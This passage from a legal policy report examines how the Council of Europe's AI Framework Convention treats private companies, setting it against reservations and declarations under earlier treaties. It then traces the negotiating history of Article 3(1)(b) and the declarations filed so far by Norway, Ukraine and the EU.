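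It is less clear whether the reservation would excuse the federal government from regulating developers itself. Under the State Department's reasoning on the Budapest Convention, it would not, because a company that sells access to a model across the country is engaged in interstate commerce, which Congress can regulate. But the looser wording of Article 33 would let an administration less willing to regulate argue that subjects traditionally left to the states, such as liability for injuries, fall outside its duties. It might not need that argument, because the private-actor declaration already allows a government to meet its duty without legislation.

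The federal government would still have to send the states the provisions that fall within their powers, recommend them and encourage the states to act on them. That would fit poorly with present policy, since in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Article 33 does not prevent Congress from overriding those laws, so the dispute between the federal government and California matters far more to a developer there than the reservation.

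### When declarations do the work of reservations

Article 34 forbids every other reservation but not interpretative declarations. A government may therefore be tempted to present a reservation as an interpretative declaration, but a statement's content, not its title, determines which it is.

The framework convention on national minorities (1995) is the best example of how much states can leave out. Like the AI convention, it sets out broad principles. It does not define "national minority", and by mid-1999 ten states had filed declarations stating which groups they meant. Denmark named only the German minority in South Jutland. Liechtenstein, Malta and Luxembourg declared that they had no national minorities, so they could ratify the treaty without accepting that anyone on their territory belonged to a protected group. Liechtenstein and Malta described their ratification as an act of solidarity.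 Only Malta made a formal reservation. Russia protested that no state could define the term for itself, but Polakiewicz thought the declarations did not change any provision, because the treaty had left the term open.

The Istanbul Convention on violence against women (2011) allows reservations to only a few provisions, but Poland, Lithuania, Croatia and Latvia filed interpretative declarations. *Reservations/Declarations under the Council of Europe Convention on Preventing and Combating Violence* examines these declarations against that narrow clause. Poland declared that it would apply the treaty in accordance with its constitution. Croatia declared that the treaty did not oblige it to introduce "gender ideology" into its legal and educational systems. Croatia's declaration changes nothing if the treaty never contained such a duty. Poland's is more troublesome because it could limit any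 provision that a Polish court later found to conflict with the constitution.

Federal states used the same method long before the AI convention included a clause allowing it. Switzerland declared in 1962 and 1991 that treaties on culture and education did not affect the powers of its cantons. Those treaties did not provide for such declarations, but no other state objected.

These cases do not prove that a ban on reservations pushes governments into declarations. The minorities convention did not ban reservations, and its explanatory report stated that they were possible within the limits of international law. States used declarations there because the key term was vague. In the Istanbul case, the narrow clause probably did encourage declarations, though domestic politics would also explain why governments wanted a public statement. The record better supports the modest conclusion that governments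 that want to limit a treaty usually find a way to do so, and that undefined terms help them at least as much as a missing reservation clause.

The Council of Europe's treaty office is the first check on disguised reservations. Polakiewicz (2018) explains in *Council of Europe Depositary Practice* that the office looks at the substance of a statement, often consults the government privately, and can refuse to register a ratification that carries a prohibited reservation. It also refuses reservations that arrive after ratification, unless a government can show that it forgot to send one its own authorities had already approved. But member governments can overrule the office. In December 1975 Turkey ratified seven treaties, one of which banned reservations, and stated that it would not carry them out in relation to the government of Cyprus. The Secretary General refused to register the ratifications.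 Two months later the governments' representatives told him to proceed, adding that registration had no effect on whether the statements were valid.

Once a state makes a reservation, it is up to the other Parties to object. They rarely do, and an objection usually leaves the treaty in force between the objecting and reserving states. For example, when Germany objected to a Portuguese reservation to the 1977 terrorism convention, it said the treaty would still apply between them.

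The human rights convention is different because its court can reject a reservation. In *Belilos v. Switzerland* (1988), a woman fined by a police board for joining an unauthorised demonstration complained that she had not had a full hearing before a court. Switzerland relied on an "interpretative declaration" that the right to a fair trial guaranteed only final control by the judiciary. The European Court of Human Rights treated the declaration as a reservation and found it invalid because it was too vague and lacked the required statement of the law concerned. Switzerland argued that no other state had objected, but the court ruled that it could still decide whether the reservation was valid, and it held Switzerland to the full right.

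The court went further in *Loizidou v. Turkey* (1995). Turkey had accepted the court's jurisdiction only for acts within its national territory. Titina Loizidou, a Greek Cypriot, complained that Turkish forces were keeping her from her land in northern Cyprus, and Turkey argued that her case fell outside its acceptance. The court struck out the territorial limit but kept the acceptance in force. As in *Belilos*, the state was bound by more than it had agreed to, although the limit here concerned the court's jurisdiction and was not a reservation to a right.

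No court can strike down a doubtful declaration under the AI convention. Article 29 tells Parties to settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means, including through the Conference of the Parties. A person could still bring a complaint about AI against a Council of Europe member state to the European Court of Human Rights, but the court would apply the human rights convention. If a government made a doubtful declaration and the treaty office accepted it, the declaration would probably stand.

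States are most likely to file such declarations on terms that the AI convention leaves undefined. The convention defines "artificial intelligence system", so states cannot supply their own definition as they did for national minorities. But it does not define "national security interests" or say when a system has been "made available for use". A government could file its own reading of either phrase and plausibly call it an interpretation.

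The required private-actor declaration gives governments more freedom than reservations do. After ratifying, a state can only narrow or withdraw a reservation, but nothing in the AI convention prevents a Party from amending its private-actor declaration to move from full application to other measures. A government would therefore not need a reservation to ease the pressure on a company.

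## How earlier treaties dealt with private companies

Governments narrowed the coverage slightly but almost never removed it when an earlier Council of Europe treaty covered private companies from the start. When a treaty let each government choose its coverage, the first choice usually lasted. The AI convention leaves much of the choice to governments, so a Party's first declaration on private actors will probably stand unless the surrounding law changes.

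Convention 108, on data protection, covered companies, except for any files a state excluded. The criminal law convention on corruption covered bribery between companies unless a state made a reservation, which expired after three years. The minorities convention concerns people, not companies, but it lets each state decide which people it protects, much as the AI convention lets each Party decide how to deal with companies. The Istanbul Convention on violence against women only asks governments to encourage companies to act.

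### Convention 108: covered unless excluded

Convention 108 applies to automated files of personal data "in the public and private sectors", so it covered a bank or a mail-order firm as soon as the company's state became a Party. Article 3(2)(a) let a state declare, on joining or at any later time, that it would not apply the convention to certain categories of files.

According to the text in the United Nations treaty series, a government could not use this option to exclude files that its domestic data protection law already covered, and it had to amend its list of exclusions whenever that law reached new categories. It also could not demand that other Parties protect the kinds of file it had excluded. In practice, the option let a government keep the treaty from applying to files that its own law did not yet cover.

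The Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention for the Protection of Individuals* reproduces the declarations of the 55 Parties. Twenty-five Parties (45%) excluded something at some point, but none excluded private companies as a group.

| Files excluded | States |
|---|---|
| Personal or household files | 20 states |
| Files or data that the law makes public | 10 states |
| Payroll, accounts and customer supply records | United Kingdom (the last for the Isle of Man only) |
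| Data about people's business or professional activity | Andorra |
| Press and broadcasting files kept to inform the public | Netherlands |
| Membership records of parties, unions and associations | Serbia |
| Files of parliaments, finance authorities or international bodies | Liechtenstein, Luxembourg, Switzerland |

Some states appear in more than one row, and the table omits state-security exclusions, which belong with the other security exemptions.

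The British exclusions mattered most to business. From 1987 the United Kingdom left out files held only for payroll and pensions, or only for accounts and transaction records. Nearly every employer and shop keeps such files. In January 2001 it withdrew these exclusions at home but kept them for Jersey, Guernsey and the Isle of Man. Parliament had already extended the law through a new Data Protection Act, which carried out a 1995 EU directive and took effect in March 2000. Changing the law before the declaration is the order expected under Article 3.

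The exclusions for published data are the most interesting to AI developers, who train models on text and images collected from the internet. In 1993 Belgium excluded data that people had made public themselves, if the processing kept to the purpose of publication. In 2011 Serbia excluded personal data published by anyone capable of looking after their own interests, regardless of the purpose of the processing. Neither exclusion helps a developer much today, because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers published data in Belgium, and Serbia passed a similar law in 2018.

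The lists no longer reliably reflect national law because governments do not have to review them on a fixed date. In 1993 the Netherlands declared that the convention would "as yet" not apply to its population register, student register or driving-licence files. More than thirty years later, that declaration was still in the Dutch government's database, although EU law had long protected such data.

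Governments could also add exclusions after joining. Latvia, Romania, Serbia and Finland filed their first exclusions between two and twenty years after ratifying, and none of them exempted companies in general. Finland excluded only private individuals' own files. Over the same period, 22 states used other options in Article 3 to widen the convention's scope, usually to files not processed automatically and sometimes to data about companies and associations.

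The declarations are strong evidence of what the Parties did, but weaker evidence that the treaty's default kept companies covered. The convention may have attracted governments that had already decided to regulate companies, because a state that did not want data protection across its whole economy could stay out, as the United States did. The eight Parties from outside Europe all joined in 2013 or later, when data protection laws for business were already common, and none of them excluded any files.

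The 2018 protocol, which has not yet entered into force, removes the option. The amended Article 3, as reproduced by GUARDINT, a research project on the oversight of intelligence agencies, requires each Party to apply the convention to all data processing under its jurisdiction in the public and private sectors. The only exclusion is for purely personal or household activities. The protocol thus abolishes the lists and gives every Party the exclusion that 20 of the 25 states had wanted.

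They probably abolished the lists because few governments still needed them. EU law already had its own household exemption and did not let member states exclude whole categories of business files, and most Parties to Convention 108 were in the EU or followed its rules closely. Security files were the main exception, so governments lost more freedom over those than over company files. Some still try to limit their commitments by declaration. In its declaration to the 2018 protocol, recorded in the Dutch Treaty Database, France stated that its legislature had meant to exempt certain security and defence processing from the duty to notify data breaches.

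### The corruption convention: covered unless reserved

The 1999 criminal law convention on corruption requires states to punish bribery between private firms as well as bribery of officials. Article 7 covers anyone who, in the course of business, offers or gives an undue advantage to someone who runs or works for a private company to get them to breach a duty. Article 8 covers anyone who asks for or accepts the bribe. Article 18 requires states to make a company liable when someone in a leading position pays a bribe for its benefit.

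Under Article 37 of the treaty, as published in the Tractatenblad, the Dutch government's treaty gazette, a state may decline to make private bribery a crime, in whole or in part. A state may not make a reservation to Article 18, so if it accepts Article 7 in full, it must also accept that companies can be liable for paying such bribes.

Governments must justify renewing these three-year reservations to the monitoring body, the Group of States against Corruption (GRECO). According to the Council of Europe's *Practical Guide of the Treaty Office* (2020), the office writes to the government twelve months before the reservation expires. If the government has not replied three months before that date, the office extends the reservation by six months and writes again. If the government still does not reply, the reservation lapses. The guide reprints a May 2016 letter giving a government that had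 missed its deadline until 1 February 2017 to act. Unlike these reservations, an exclusion under Convention 108 stays on the list if the government forgets about it.

At least ten of the 48 states that have ratified the Criminal Law Convention on Corruption limited their duties on private bribery. The Dutch government published the reservations to the treaty as they stood at different dates, so readers can trace changes. The main lists are the Tractatenblad's *Verdrag inzake de strafrechtelijke bestrijding van corruptie* (2002), its updated versions in the Tractatenblad (2006, 2011), and the Dutch Treaty Database's *Criminal Law Convention on Corruption* (2025).

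| State (year of ratification) | What it did not accept | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Czech Republic (2000) | Punishing conduct outside its criminal code | Renewed in 2005, gone by 2023 |
| Hungary (2000) | Punishing foreigners who took bribes in business abroad | Renewed in 2004 and 2007, gone by 2023 |
| Slovenia (2000) | Punishing people who accepted an offer or promise of a bribe | Gone by 2011 |
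| Bulgaria (2001) | Punishing conduct outside its criminal code | Gone by January 2006 |
| Poland (2002) | Punishing conduct outside its criminal code | Narrowed in 2006, withdrawn in 2009 |
| Portugal (2002) | Punishing bribes that neither distorted competition nor caused others a loss | Renewed in 2005, gone by 2011 |
| United Kingdom (2003) | Punishing bribes paid to a third party | Renewed in 2007 and 2009, withdrawn in 2012 |
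| Belgium (2004) | Punishing bribes that the employer knew of or had authorised | Still listed, last recorded renewal in 2016 |
| Andorra (2008) | Punishing conduct outside its criminal code | Still listed, renewed in 2023 |
| Italy (2013) | Prosecuting most cases without a complaint from the victim | Withdrawn in 2019 |

Eight of the ten reservations are gone. Poland, the United Kingdom and Italy formally withdrew theirs. The other five appear on one list but not the next, so their governments may have withdrawn them or let them lapse. The status of the remaining two is uncertain. Belgium's last recorded renewal expired in 2019, and the entry may be out of date. Andorra's three-year renewal dates from September 2023, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Verdrag inzake de strafrechtelijke bestrijding van corruptie*, so the reservation needed another renewal in 2026.

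The British case shows how a reservation with an expiry date can keep a gap in the law on a government's agenda. When the United Kingdom ratified in 2003, it explained that a 1906 statute did not cover a bribe paid to someone other than the employee being influenced, and that a draft bill would close the gap. The bill met criticism in Parliament, and the government never formally introduced it. When it renewed the reservation in 2007, the government reported that it had asked the Law Commission, an independent body that reviews the law, for a new draft. The Bribery Act 2010 came into force in July 2011 and closed the gap, so the government withdrew the reservation in December 2012, nine years after ratifying.

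Poland at first refused to punish anything its criminal code did not already cover. In 2006 it accepted the treaty's rules for bribes to company leaders and others with real influence over a firm's decisions, but only where the conduct could damage the firm, distort competition or secure an improper preference. In 2009 it withdrew the remaining limits. Italy's reservation ended in October 2019, after a law passed that January let prosecutors act without a complaint from the victim.

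Besides the expiry of their reservations, these governments faced pressure from the EU. In 2003 the EU adopted a framework decision that required its members to make private bribery a crime by July 2005. Seven of the eight states that gave up their reservations were EU members at the time, and the eighth, Bulgaria, was preparing to join. Andorra, which has kept its reservation, has never been a member.

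Article 12 of the treaty, on trading in influence, offers a useful comparison. It covers paying someone who claims to be able to sway an official's decision. States could enter a reservation to it for the same three years and had to give GRECO the same explanation, but the EU had no matching rule. At least 18 states entered reservations, and the latest lists still include eight: Belgium, Denmark, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Denmark has kept renewing its reservation since it ratified the treaty in 2000.

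| Reservation | States that made it | No longer listed | Share gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private bribery (Articles 7 and 8) | 10 | 8 | 80% |
| Trading in influence (Article 12) | 18 | 10 | 56% |

The difference suggests that EU law helped to remove the reservations on private bribery, although with so few states it could partly be chance. Several governments also objected specifically to Article 12, on trading in influence, because they thought it came too close to ordinary lobbying. But ten governments gave up their reservations on trading in influence without an EU rule on the subject, so expiry and review probably had some effect of their own, even though governments could renew their reservations indefinitely.

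GRECO's influence is hard to see in the notices because many governments renewed their reservations in a single sentence. Governments had to give their reasons to GRECO, not the Treaty Office, so a short notice does not mean that a government gave none. The clearest evidence of pressure comes from Monaco, which in 2022 narrowed a reservation about crimes committed abroad, explaining that it had amended its law to comply with a GRECO recommendation. That reservation concerned the jurisdiction of Monaco's courts, so the case is better evidence about expiring reservations in general than about company bribery.

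Governments could also narrow the private-bribery rules without a reservation, by making a declaration. When Germany ratified in 2017, it declared that "in the course of business activity" referred to the purchase of goods or commercial services, which leaves out business dealings that involve no such purchase. Germany has renewed the declaration along with its reservations.

The United States signed the corruption convention in October 2000 but has never ratified it, so it is not bound by the rule that makes governments reconsider their exceptions.

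### The minorities convention: each state decides

The negotiators of the framework convention on national minorities left "national minority" undefined because they could not find a definition that all member states would support. Governments filled the gap with declarations. Denmark's covered only its German minority. Germany named its Danish and Sorbian minorities and said it would also apply the treaty to the Frisians and to the German Sinti and Roma. Members of all four groups had to be German citizens, so the treaty did not protect immigrant communities without German nationality.

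Instead of listing its minorities, Estonia defined a minority as Estonian citizens who had long-standing ties to the country, differed from Estonians in ethnicity, culture, religion or language, and wanted to preserve their identity. The citizenship condition excluded many of Estonia's Russian speakers, who had arrived in the Soviet period and did not hold Estonian citizenship after independence.

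An advisory committee of independent experts reviews each state's record about every five years. It reads the government's report, visits the country and publishes an opinion. The Committee of Ministers then adopts its own conclusions. The experts accepted that the missing definition gave governments some discretion, but not to draw arbitrary or unjustified distinctions between groups. They asked governments to consider, article by article, which rights other groups, including non-citizens, could share. Only some articles, such as those on place names in a minority language, make sense solely for long-established communities.

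The experts pressed Denmark to reconsider excluding other groups, such as Greenlanders and Roma, and they judged Estonia's citizenship condition unsuitable for a country with so many non-citizens. Neither government changed its declaration, though Estonia let non-citizens benefit from much of the treaty in practice. Germany continued to limit coverage to its four groups.

Coverage widened in a few other countries. The United Kingdom, which had filed no definition, recognised the Cornish as a national minority in 2014, after years of campaigning in Cornwall and questions from the committee. North Macedonia amended its declaration in 2004 to add the Bosniaks, mainly under pressure from the domestic peace settlement that followed the armed conflict of 2001 and led to constitutional changes.

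These examples suggest that governments are sometimes more generous in practice than their declarations promise, but seldom rewrite the declarations. The evidence is moderate because it covers more than two decades of published opinions but only a few well-known cases, which cannot show how often governments changed position. Governments may also have been more stubborn about minority rights, which involve questions of national identity, than they would be about AI companies. Commercial pressure could make them just as stubborn about AI companies, though.

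### The Istanbul Convention: encouragement only

Article 17 of the Istanbul Convention requires Parties to "encourage" the private sector, the technology sector and the media to take part in making policy and to set their own guidelines and standards to prevent violence against women, while respecting the independence of the media and freedom of expression. Parties must also work with companies to teach children, parents and teachers how to deal with degrading sexual or violent content. A company that does none of this does not breach the Convention, and its government has still met its duty if it genuinely tried to persuade the company.

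GREVIO, a group of independent experts, monitors the treaty by evaluating Parties one by one. Its country reports have generally found voluntary codes for journalists and broadcasters and some projects with employers. GREVIO has also often found that sensational reporting and degrading images of women continued despite the codes, and it has asked governments to promote such standards more actively. In its 2021 general recommendation on online violence, it called on governments to involve internet companies more closely. It addressed governments because the treaty gave it no power over the companies.

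Stricter duties came from the EU's Digital Services Act of 2022, which requires the largest online platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, including risks of gender-based violence. It allows fines of up to 6% of a platform's worldwide turnover. The Act is a general law on online services, and Article 17 had at most a minor influence on it.

Article 17 provides the weakest evidence from the four treaties. Reservations have a recorded date when governments make and withdraw them, but there is no comparable record of encouragement. If a newspaper group adopts a code, it is hard to tell whether the government's encouragement, public criticism or the group's own editors brought it about. GREVIO also evaluates what governments have done, so its reports cannot measure how much companies changed. There seems to be no good evidence that a duty to encourage companies produces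 rules that bind them.

### Comparing the four treaties

The AI convention shares features with each of the four treaties.

| Treaty | Position if a government did nothing | Did its choice expire? | Who reviewed it? | Did coverage widen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convention 108 | Companies covered | No | A committee of the Parties' representatives | Slightly by declaration, more through domestic law |
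| Corruption convention | Private bribery covered | Yes, every three years | GRECO, through peer review by member states | Yes, in eight of the ten states with reservations |
| Minorities convention | Unclear, as the treaty has no definition | No | Independent experts, then the Committee of Ministers | Sometimes in practice, seldom by declaration |
| Istanbul Convention, Article 17 | Companies free to decide | No choice to expire | GREVIO, a group of independent experts | No good evidence that the article widened it |
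| AI convention, Article 3(1)(b) | Not possible, since each Party must file a declaration | No | The Conference of the Parties, made up of governments | Too early to tell |

When a treaty covers companies by default, governments leave that coverage in place. This is the best-supported pattern, because it rests on a nearly complete register for Convention 108 and on the 38 ratifying states with no recorded limit on the private-bribery rules. The evidence is weaker if reluctant governments never joined these treaties, which is possible. The AI convention has no such default. A government that files its declaration must choose between full application and other measures, so it cannot end up with full application by failing to act.

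There is moderate evidence that expiry dates help to widen coverage. Reservations to the Istanbul Convention also expire, after five years, but they do not concern Article 17. The corruption convention is therefore the only one of the four in which exceptions for companies had an expiry date, and EU law was pushing most of the same governments in the same direction. The effect is still plausible, because a government that must renew a reservation every three years has to find an official to defend it. Governments do not have to defend their old declarations under Convention 108 or the minorities convention by any fixed date. Under the AI convention, each Party must report to the Conference of the Parties, and other governments could use those reports to ask why it chose other measures, but its declaration remains valid whatever it answers.

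Independent review seems to have achieved less where declarations do not expire. The minorities convention's expert reviewers are more independent of governments than GRECO's peer reviewers, yet Denmark and Estonia kept their declarations. A comparison of only two treaties on very different subjects cannot show that expiry matters more than independence. But it does give a reason for caution about the AI convention, which has neither an expiry date for declarations nor an independent international body to review them.

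EU law or new domestic legislation accounts for much of the widening under all these treaties except the minorities convention. The United Kingdom changed its data protection law before its declaration and its bribery law before its reservation. Italy also changed its law first. The treaties may have added pressure, particularly in the bribery cases, but the treaty record usually changed after domestic law did. The selection of cases could exaggerate this pattern, because governments give reasons more often when they can point to a new law. The comparison also omits treaties that never entered into force, such as those on liability.

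Frontier developers will therefore usually learn of new duties earlier from national legislation than from the declarations. If a Party outside the EU has chosen other measures and its parliament starts work on a binding AI law, developers can expect new duties whether or not the government amends its declaration. If no such law is in preparation, the record of these four treaties gives little reason to expect the government to move to full application on its own.

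## What states have declared about private companies under the AI convention

By late October 2026, only three of the AI convention's 21 signatories had filed a declaration on how they would apply it to private companies. Norway chose full application, Ukraine chose other measures, and the EU undertook to apply Chapters II to VI to companies through its AI Act. The other 18, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, do not have to decide until they ratify. Governments usually kept their first choice under earlier treaties, so the wording of these declarations and of the clause they are made under matters.

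### How the choice entered the treaty

The first negotiating text, the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), would have applied to an AI system from its design onwards, whether "public or private actors" were responsible for it. Governments would also have had to make the developers and users of systems with significant risks take preventive measures and keep records of them. The Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) kept the same scope and added an article on essential services, such as health care, housing and finance, that named private actors.

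Both early drafts came from the committee's chair. Governments began serious bargaining only in spring 2023, after the EU had given its negotiators a mandate. The drafts therefore show what the chair thought desirable, and they are poor evidence that governments ever agreed to cover companies in full.

The Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (July 2023) no longer contained the phrase about public and private actors. Article 4 still covered companies, because it applied to every AI system that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, whoever built or used it. An asterisk marked the article as the chair's proposal, which the delegations had not yet discussed.

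Pressure to exclude private companies came mainly from the United States. *From EU’s AI ambitions at risk*, a June 2023 Euractiv article reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, described the push as American-led. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) gives the fullest account of the dispute, based largely on interviews. American negotiators wanted an opt-in model, which would leave companies out unless a government chose to include them. The European Commission wanted an opt-out model, which would cover companies unless a government exempted them.

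Hoxtell attributes the American position to the limits of the president's powers. Congress was still debating AI legislation, and the Biden administration's executive order on AI applied largely to federal agencies. American officials could promise to govern the use of AI by the government and its contractors, but not to regulate the rest of the industry. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom backed the American position.

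By December 2023 the committee had three competing versions, which the Council of Europe's *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) printed side by side.

| Text | Rule for companies that do not act for the state |
|---|---|
| June 2022 and January 2023 drafts | The convention applies as it does to public bodies |
| July 2023 draft, and Option A of December 2023 | The convention applies to any system that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law |
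| Option B, December 2023 | Each Party takes "appropriate steps" to realise the convention |
| Option C, December 2023 | The convention applies, but each Party need only take steps to address companies' risks "progressively" |
| Proposals before the last meeting, March 2024 | The convention applies unless a Party opts out |
| Final text, March 2024 | Each Party addresses the risks and declares how |

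The meeting of 23 to 26 January 2024 ended in stalemate. According to Akin's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024), the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom threatened not to sign a treaty that applied to private companies. During the meeting, SIIA (2024), an American software industry association, wrote to Secretary of State Antony Blinken to oppose binding standards for private industry. It warned against handing American regulatory authority to an "unelected European body" while Congress was still debating the rules.

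The large developers seem to have worried less. Meta and Microsoft took part in the committee's meetings, but Hoxtell found that industry attendance fell considerably after the July 2023 draft. American companies expected no new rules from the treaty, and companies in the EU would have to obey the AI Act anyway.

The EU then offered an opt-out with a time limit, according to the National Law Review's *Heavyweight Fight, Did the US or EU KO the AI Treaty?* (2024), but the other side did not accept it. The drafting group, which only potential Parties could attend, produced the final wording in the last days of the talks. Hoxtell credits the Commission with one gain, the requirement that every Party state its choice publicly.

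Stoyanova warns that the influence of any single state is hard to document because the negotiating positions remain confidential. But interviews, press reports, lawyers' notes and an industry letter all describe the United States as leading the resistance to covering companies. The explanation of its motives is less certain because it rests largely on what officials told an interviewer afterwards.

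### The objections and the defence

The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, whose members come from national parliaments, was among the critics. In April 2024 it unanimously adopted an opinion on the draft that called the separate treatment of companies "a significant loophole". Its rapporteur, Ævarsdóttir (2024), wrote in *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* that letting each Party choose how to treat companies made the treaty's obligations hard to predict. She also thought this choice was at odds with the case law of the European Court of Human Rights, which requires states to protect people from abuses by private actors as well as by officials.

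Ævarsdóttir would have accepted an opt-out on strict conditions, since the treaty would then have covered companies by default. She proposed no amendment because she thought renegotiating the compromise was unrealistic. She expected every member state that ratified to apply the treaty fully to companies, and the Assembly called on them to do so.

Her report also collects others' objections. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees privacy in the EU's institutions, said that limiting the treaty to public authorities "would contradict the overall policy objective". The European network of national human rights institutions saw "an important protection gap", because the text allowed non-binding measures for companies. Civil society groups told the negotiators that leaving companies out would give them "a blank check". The Center for AI and Digital Policy wrote in its *CAIDP statement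 on AI Committee draft recommendation* that states from outside the Council of Europe had shut non-governmental organisations out of the drafting, but it still called the treaty a milestone.

Most leading AI companies are outside Europe, so defenders of the compromise argue that a treaty signed only by European governments could do little about them. Hoxtell reports that Germany, France, Spain and several other EU states, as well as the Commission, preferred broad membership to strict wording. They could accept looser wording because the AI Act would bind companies in the EU whatever the treaty required. People in countries without such a law have the most to lose from it.

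Defenders can also point out that the clause exempts nobody completely. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, Article 3(1)(b) obliges all Parties to address the risks that companies create, including Parties that reject full application. Hoxtell calls the result an opt-in and at one point describes the treaty as excluding the private sector, but the text does not go that far.

A civil society letter to Blinken argued that if American law could not accommodate the treaty, the United States should take an exception for itself rather than ask everyone else to accept weaker safeguards. An opt-out clause would have allowed this. American companies would have been in the same legal position as under the final text, because Washington could have exempted them. The only difference is that Washington would have had to do so openly, an embarrassment that, as Hoxtell notes, the final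 text spares it.

The concession therefore made little difference to American companies, but it removed the default for every other country. Whether it was worthwhile depends on whether the signatories ratify. All five governments that had threatened to stay away signed, but none had ratified by October 2026. If the United Kingdom, Canada or Japan ratifies, the treaty will have gained a Party that might have stayed out under a stricter text.

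### What Article 3(1)(b) requires

The treaty text, which the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) reproduces, works in five steps.

1. It identifies the companies. They are all private actors except those working on behalf of a public authority, and the duty concerns only AI activities that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.
2. It imposes the duty. Each Party "shall address risks and impacts" from those activities, in a manner that conforms with the convention's object and purpose.
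3. It requires the declaration. When a state signs or ratifies, it must specify whether it will meet the duty by applying Chapters II to VI to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures".
4. It allows changes. A Party may amend its declaration at any time, in the same way as it made it.
5. It sets a floor. A Party may not use the clause to reduce its existing international obligations on human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

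According to the explanatory report, the second step requires a government to adopt or maintain measures, and merely acknowledging a risk is not enough. The measures need not include legislation, and voluntary ones can be appropriate. A government could plausibly rely on a code of conduct that it had negotiated with developers. Its case would be weaker if it relied on safety policies that companies had written entirely by themselves, since it would then have taken no measure of its own.

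The floor in the fifth step matters more in Europe than elsewhere. Members of the Council of Europe must answer to the European Court of Human Rights for failing to protect people from certain harms by companies. The United States, Canada and Japan are outside that court's jurisdiction, so they could rely on looser measures with less legal risk.

Paragraph 31 of the explanatory report adds that the Secretary General will send each declaration to the other Parties immediately. Those Parties will know which choice a government has made, but not necessarily what it plans to do, because the treaty has no rule on how much detail a declaration must contain.

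### Whether the two choices really differ

Stoyanova doubts that there is a clear line between applying the treaty to companies in full and taking other measures. A state that chooses full application would regulate companies in terms similar to the treaty's, perhaps through legislation on reliability or human dignity. A state that chooses other measures seems to have more discretion. Yet the explanatory report uses the same general terms for both choices when it describes which measures meet the duty, and it accepts administrative and voluntary measures. Stoyanova concludes that the treaty regulates companies indirectly in either case, by obliging states to protect people from them.

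When the Council of Europe announced the treaty's adoption, it encouraged this reading by describing the options as "two ways of complying with its principles and obligations", as if both had the same result.

The treaty text supports a narrower distinction between full application and other measures. A Party that has chosen full application must be able to show that it has measures for companies on everything in Chapters II to VI, including documenting risks, testing, complaints and telling people that they are dealing with an AI system. A Party that has chosen other measures need only show that it is addressing the risks, and it could leave out complaints altogether if it had a reasonable alternative.

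On this reading, the choice determines which subjects a government's measures must cover, but not whether those measures have legal force, because the treaty's general rule on implementation lets governments use non-binding instruments under both options. Stoyanova is therefore right about the point that matters most to a company. A developer could face stricter rules in a country that chose other measures and passed a tough AI law than in one that chose full application and relied on guidance, so the declaration is only a rough guide to a company's duties.

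### Norway and Ukraine

The convention's entry in the Dutch treaty database contains the text of all three declarations. Norway filed its declaration on 5 September 2024, the day the treaty opened for signature. It declared that it "shall apply" Chapters II to VI to the activities of private actors. Norway's commitment is the broadest of the three because it names no law and is not limited to particular activities or sectors.

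Norway has not yet ratified the convention, and its promise about private companies may add little to its obligations, because the AI Act will probably apply there through the European Economic Area.

Ukraine signed on 15 May 2025 and declared that it would take other appropriate measures. The declaration otherwise mostly repeats the wording of Article 3(1)(b), and it names no measure, authority or date. The explanatory report says declarations are required for legal certainty and transparency, but other governments can learn from this one only that Ukraine has not promised full application. No state had objected by October 2026. Later declarations may be just as short if they follow Ukraine's.

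Ukraine's choice fits its domestic policy. In 2023 its government published a plan to start with voluntary tools for companies and later adopt a law modelled on the AI Act. Ukraine's choice also disproves Ævarsdóttir's expectation that all member states would choose full application, at least for the declarations filed at signature. One of the two member states that have declared did as the Assembly asked.

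### The EU's declaration

When the EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026, it declared that it would apply Chapters II to VI to private actors "placing on the market, making available and using" AI systems in the EU. It would do so by implementing the AI Act, though other EU law might contribute. The declaration covers all 27 member states, so France and Germany will not make separate choices.

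The market vocabulary comes from the legal basis for the EU's membership. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision* (2025), the draft decision for joining the convention, relies on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which gives the EU power over its internal market. The EU would therefore join a human rights treaty under the same power it mainly relied on for the AI Act, a law about products.

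The wording changed slightly along the way. In the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), the summary of the draft declaration referred to companies "placing on the market, putting into service, and using" AI systems. The adopted text has "making available" in place of "putting into service". The AI Act gives each term a precise meaning:

- "Placing on the market" is the first time anyone supplies a system or general-purpose model in the EU.
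- "Making available" is any commercial supply for distribution or use there, whether or not the customer pays.
- "Putting into service" is supplying a system for first use directly to the organisation that will use it, or for the supplier's own use.

The adopted wording names companies further down the supply chain, such as a cloud provider that resells access to another company's model. It no longer names a company that builds a system only for its own use, but "using" should still cover that company once it runs the system. The change makes no practical difference for most developers.

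The EU's declaration refers to the "activities of private actors placing on the market, making available and using" AI systems, which can be read in two ways. If the words from "placing" onward describe the companies, the EU has promised to apply the convention to everything such companies do with AI, including design and training. If they describe the activities, the promise begins only when a system reaches the market. The explanatory report supports the wider reading, because under it, systems made available for use are expected to comply in their design and development too. The declaration's reference to the AI Act supports the narrower one, since most of that law's duties depend on a system or model reaching the EU market.

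The declaration, like the convention, also mentions only AI systems. The AI Act distinguishes general-purpose models from the systems built with them, so a company that licensed only a model to other businesses could argue that it fell outside the declaration. The company would gain almost nothing, because the Act's separate rules for such models apply without the treaty.

The declaration adds an obligation that the EU owes to other Parties. The Commission argued in its proposal that the Act covered the convention's duties "to a large extent". If the EU later cut the Act back so far that it no longer gave effect to Chapters II to VI, another Party could complain of a breach. The EU could avoid the complaint by amending its declaration, but it would have to do so publicly. This modest safeguard protects the convention's general principles more than any specific duty of a developer.

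### EU rules between EU states

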